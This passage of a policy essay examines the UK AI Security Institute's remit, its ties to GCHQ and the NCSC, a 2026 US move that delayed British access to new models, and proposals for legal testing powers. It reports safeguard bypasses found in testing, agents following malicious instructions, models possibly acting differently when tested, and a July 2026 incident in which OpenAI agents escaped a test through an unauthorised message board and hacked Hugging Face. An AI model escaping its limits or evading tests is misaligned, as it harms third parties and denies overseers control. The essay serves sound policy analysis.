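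The institute's work changed less than its name did, because it had tested from the beginning whether models could help people with weapons and hacking. The word "security" also doesn't limit the institute to harm that hostile people cause. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the government included "risks from autonomous systems" in the institute's remit.

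There is a good case for a narrow remit, because about 100 specialists can't study every harm from AI, and the state knows things about weapons and hacking that universities don't. The new name also suited the politics of the time. Three days before Kyle's announcement, US Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of the technology industry, objected to AISI's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* treats the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI, and warns that military AI systems have security weaknesses of their own. A body that helps the armed forces adopt a model may be slower to criticise it. But the defence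 laboratory employs some of the few people in Britain who can judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work, so AISI has a reason to work with it that is unrelated to equipping the armed forces.

Other critics were more concerned about what the institute had dropped. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was deeply concerned that the new remit explicitly left out bias. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) credits the government with important steps on national security, but describes prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It found that many regulators have some responsibility for such harms, but no single body coordinates them.

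AISI doesn't have to do that job itself, but its narrow remit is easier to defend if somebody else does, and the committee found gaps. A remit can also affect what experts notice. Ciaran Martin regretted that the NCSC's origins in GCHQ had drawn its attention to hostile states while criminal gangs grew more capable.

### What a test can show

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks and gives AISI access to a nearly finished version. The testers usually send it tasks over the internet rather than receiving a copy of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. One group asks the model how to grow a dangerous virus, and biologists mark the answers. Another puts the model in an isolated network to test how far it can break into other machines. A third looks for ways round its safeguards. The developer receives the findings and can strengthen a safeguard,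 delay the release or release the model as planned.

If the testers extract dangerous instructions from a model, they have shown that it can produce them. Showing that a model won't do harm is much harder. Suppose they give an AI agent 1,000 tasks and it never exceeds its instructions. By a standard statistical rule, they can then be 95% confident only that its failure rate on similar tasks is below about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000). If customers gave it a million tasks a day, that would allow up to 3,000 failures a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

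The NCSC's schemes draw on better-established knowledge than AI testing does. Installing updates closes known holes, and the inspectors of Huawei's code could compare it with good industry practice. AI testers have no agreed standard for a safe model. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI said it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested, although the time this took had risen from minutes to hours between some generations of models. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) similarly says that advanced models are pushing American testing to its limits.

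### AISI's links with GCHQ

Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, served as AISI's interim director in 2025. AISI, GCHQ and the NCSC are also partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which ministers announced in November 2024 with £8.22 million of public money. Its other partners include the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute. The partners study how hostile states might use AI and how to protect AI systems from attack.

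In announcing the new name, the government said AISI would work with the laboratory and build on the NCSC's expertise (the announcement is reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*). It called the NCSC the national technical authority for "cyber security, including AI". The NCSC therefore has the authority to say how a bank should protect its AI system from hackers, while AISI studies what the system might do on its own or to help a hacker. The two subjects overlap when a model can find flaws in other people's software.

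In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), specialists from the NCSC and AISI discuss how AI developers could adapt software companies' programmes for collecting reports of flaws, so that outsiders could report ways round AI safeguards. The comparison works well up to a point, but a software company can often fix a flaw with one update, while an AI developer that blocks one trick may find that a slightly different one still works.

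### Washington looks first

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI arranges voluntary tests with developers and focuses on risks to national security, including hacking and biological weapons. It also examines foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test the model, because the company had published the model's weights.

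In 2026 other parts of the American government took much more control over who could use new models. An executive order in June disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a "voluntary framework" that would let officials see the best models up to 30 days before release. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

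By July the administration was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that it approves releases, according to a CNBC report reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial may be legally accurate, but developers had a strong reason to treat a request as an order after Anthropic had lost the use of two products for almost three weeks.

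The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and only a group of American organisations could use it. It was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

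The White House then changed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a *Telegraph* report of 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI regained access after 17 days. This counts from the first press report of the request to the report of its reversal, so AISI probably waited longer for Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

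No British rule required either company to share anything. The interruption was short, but it came just when new models were ready for testing.

### Incidents without an attacker

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody seems to have told the agents to attack the company. Investigators usually look for a criminal or a foreign state behind a break-in, but this one came from a developer's test. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident to ministers and asked whether they still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

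In response, the government announced on 12 October that it would set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and that AISI and the NCSC would work out how to respond to them. The Cabinet Office expects such an incident to spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally plan for. Ministers would also consider using the cyber security bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control. The bill already covered attacks on those services, but the new work also covers harm that an AI system could cause even when nobody is misusing it.

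The same day, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that early laws to protect children in mills and factories had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them until it appointed four factory inspectors in 1833. The precedent is awkward for AISI because those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission and make rules for it, whereas AISI's staff need the developer's agreement before they can start. The speech committed the government to building expertise but gave the institute no new powers.

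The AI Security Institute (2026) sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November, and the government published it the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides a transcript of him reading parts of it to a committee of MPs. The institute believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but was "highly uncertain". Developers were already using AI to build their next models. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes another passage, which says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The newspaper also attributes to the letter a statement that AI able to improve itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript those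 are Burnham's own words.

The letter had a quick political effect. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed four principles for an international agreement in 2027. They cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and the use of AI for good. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's help to other countries and to developers, who can still refuse it. The last budget had put another £500 million into AI testing and cyber defence, though the published total doesn't show how much is for AISI.

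Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and victims may have become more likely to suspect AI, so the comparison is cause for concern but not a reliable measure of how the number of attacks changed.

### Testing by permission

Huawei accepted inspection to win British contracts. AI developers let AISI test their models for less definite reasons, such as free expert advice, a better reputation and perhaps a smaller risk of regulation. In both cases the company controls much of what its examiners see.

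The board overseeing Huawei's inspectors published reassuring reports while the inspectors still had only part of the code. AISI could make the same mistake if it had five days to test a model and announced that it had found nothing serious without mentioning the time limit. It could reduce this risk by publishing the length of each test, the version it tested and any access it requested but did not receive. If a developer refused to allow this, the refusal would be useful information for its customers.

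The inspectors also struggled to prove that the code they had read was the code in the product. Part of this check is easier for AI, because a developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights that AISI tested and later show that the weights it runs for customers have the same fingerprint. AISI would still need a way to confirm which weights the developer's computers were using. Even then, the same model may behave differently if the developer changes its standing instructions or a customer gives it access to a bank account. The Cabinet Office plans to support research on "AI verification", or checking companies' claims about how they build and test their systems.

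Burnham's third principle goes further. He told MPs that independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Britain tried something close to this with Huawei, whose inspectors were on the company's payroll. The inspectors learned a great deal, but Huawei's engineers could still ignore them.

The US government decided the outcome in both cases. American sanctions on Huawei in 2020 made its equipment too hard for the NCSC to assess, and an American request in 2026 kept new models from AISI. British testers can have a good relationship with a company and still lose access because a third party objects.

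When ministers finally acted on Huawei, they gave orders to British telecoms operators. They could try the same with AI by telling hospitals and power companies not to use a powerful model unless AISI had tested it. Developers, even those based in California, would then have a commercial reason to keep giving AISI access. However, such a ban would not stop an AI agent running on a computer abroad from attacking a British hospital.

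The government promised that AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). If a developer publishes a model's weights, AISI can test it without permission, keep its copy and repeat the tests for years. But it usually gets that copy when everyone else does, so it can't prevent the release, and nobody can recall the model if the tests find problems.

### Which of the NCSC's reasons hold for AI?

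Official documents link AISI to the NCSC more often than they compare the two, so most comparisons in the table are inferences from each body's record.

| Feature | The NCSC's reason | Does it hold for AI? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The specialists were already in GCHQ | Only for hacking; most AI specialists work in companies | Inference, using Cavanaugh and Camilleri on recruitment |
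| Special information | GCHQ can see what attackers are doing | Partly; AISI mainly needs unreleased models | Inference |
| Voluntary cooperation | Companies confide in a body that can't punish them | For incidents more than for tests | Inference |
| Publication | Published reasoning earns trust | Yes, except for details that would help make weapons | Inference |
| Incident response | Victims need expert help quickly | Yes, but the developer has to help too | The Cabinet Office on joint work; the rest is inference |
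| Distance from regulators | Other bodies already had the power to compel | Not yet; no regulator oversees the developers as such | Inference |
| Placement | Access to secrets and to GCHQ's staff | Weakly | Inference |

GCHQ could not have supplied most of the people AISI needed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting leading specialists even though it pays less than companies do. Many AI researchers come from abroad, so GCHQ's vetting would have made recruitment harder, as it did for Huawei's inspectors. AISI may also struggle to keep its specialists. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, as co-founder and chief scientist of another organisation, Resolution. The argument for gathering scarce experts in one place is as good for AI as it was for cyber security,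 but AI experts are better gathered outside GCHQ.

Intelligence can help answer some of AISI's questions. GCHQ might learn that a terrorist group was trying to get past a model's safeguards, or that foreign spies had stolen a developer's weights. But it probably can't use interception to predict how a new American model will behave. AISI needs access to the developer's model for that. A vetted liaison team could bring AISI the relevant secrets without making all its staff part of GCHQ.

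The number of companies makes a bigger difference. If one of 20 banks won't tell the NCSC about an attack, the other 19 may have seen the same software, but if one of the few leading AI developers withholds a model, AISI can't learn about it from a competitor. AISI can therefore rely less on goodwill than the NCSC can. It might also need goodwill less, because its testers can observe what a model does whether or not the developer is candid. Candour matters more when AISI wants to know how the developer trained the model, or what went wrong in an internal test. Developers could easily stop reporting near misses honestly if a report led straight to a fine.

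AISI can be more open about its work than the NCSC. It belongs to an ordinary government department rather than an intelligence agency, so the Freedom of Information Act covers it, although officials can withhold damaging or confidential material. AISI also publishes Inspect, its testing software, which other countries' institutes use. This lets outsiders check its methods even when it can't publish a model's answer about a virus.

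Stated openness hasn't always meant quick access. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained to de Zoete that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Byrne also told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on its use of AI for safety. A test report is less useful to the public if the developer can edit it, even if the testers have seen everything.

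In an emergency, AISI and the NCSC would need each other. If a hospital's AI booking agent found an administrator's password, entered the systems of three other hospitals and started moving appointments, the NCSC could tell the hospitals how to shut it out. AISI could try to reproduce the behaviour in an isolated network, which might show whether other agents were likely to do the same. Only the developer could see and switch off the same agent at thousands of other customers. The most important people to include in a British response plan are therefore agreed contacts at each developer who can be reached at night.

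Placing AISI inside GCHQ would bring its cyber testers closer to Britain's best hackers but would make other work harder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an "honest broker" in technical disputes because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Burnham has just offered AISI's help to governments outside Britain's circle of allies, but they might be less willing to accept part of an intelligence agency in that role. The Cabinet Office has drawbacks too. The institute has changed its name and its department in under three years, while the NCSC stayed in GCHQ through the same reorganisation. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter reached the Prime Minister at once, but they work for the government whose policy they might need to criticise.

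### Would a legal right to test help?

The developers at the Bletchley summit agreed to submit new models for testing. By May 2024, MPs on the Commons science committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that didn't, according to Wired-Gov. Labour won that year's election after promising binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. More than two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of such models.

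The committee praised AISI's work but listed ten gaps around it. AISI has no guaranteed access to models before release, developers don't have to report incidents, and nobody has the power to stop a release when AISI and the company disagree about the danger. The committee wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and powers over model access and deployment.

The last gap has already caused an argument in the House of Lords. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer says AISI found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch, and that Anthropic "released regardless". The peer wanted AISI to be able to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. The peer did not mention what Anthropic changed after hearing the results. AISI has also found some way round every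 system's safeguards, so a rule that blocked any model with a weakness would block them all. Someone must still decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and the developer currently makes that decision.

Ministers have preferred to leave most AI regulation to the bodies that already oversee hospitals, banks and other users of AI. A similar arrangement works fairly well for the NCSC, whose advice on essential services goes to regulators who can enforce it. It works less well for overseeing AI developers, because a hospital regulator can't make an American company hand over a model or explain how it trained one. Before AISI's advice on developers could be enforced in the same way, Britain would need to create a regulator for them.

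It could instead give the powers to AISI. That would be quicker, and the staff who understood the test would make the decision. But they would also spend more time in court defending decisions based on test methods that the institute itself considers limited. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching these specialists, even with new tasks that involve no enforcement. They suggest that AISI help set requirements for commercial AI testers, and that Britain's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. The NCSC's assurance schemes work in much the same way, and the same conflict of interest would arise if developers chose and paid their own examiners.

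A right of access would be useful even without a power to ban. AISI could insist on enough time to test and on seeing a version of the model without safeguards, and a company could no longer legally refuse. The right would be hard to enforce abroad, and the committee accepts that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch it there months late or not at all. If the US government ordered an American company to withhold a model that British law required it to hand over, the company would probably obey the US government.
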